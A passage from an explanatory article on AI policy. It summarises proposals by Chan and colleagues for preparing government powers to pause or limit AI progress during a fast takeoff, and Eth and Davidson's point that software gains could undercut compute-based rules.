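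A developer that pauses loses more of its lead in a faster takeoff. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that freely available models were about four months behind the best private ones. At the present pace, a two-week pause would use up about an eighth of that lead. If a rival were improving ten times as fast, it would make 20 weeks' worth of today's progress in those two weeks, enough to wipe out the lead. Companies and governments that find it hard to pause now would find it much harder during a fast takeoff.

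Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare the means in advance. They suggest limits on how much AI's abilities may increase within a given period, ways to check that other countries are complying, and arrangements with data centres for pausing particular kinds of AI research. They also warn that a government could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favoured one. Eth and Davidson add that many proposed rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and that fast enough improvement in software would let companies build dangerous systems well below that limit. Inspectors could still find the data centres, but they would also need to know what the machines were working on.
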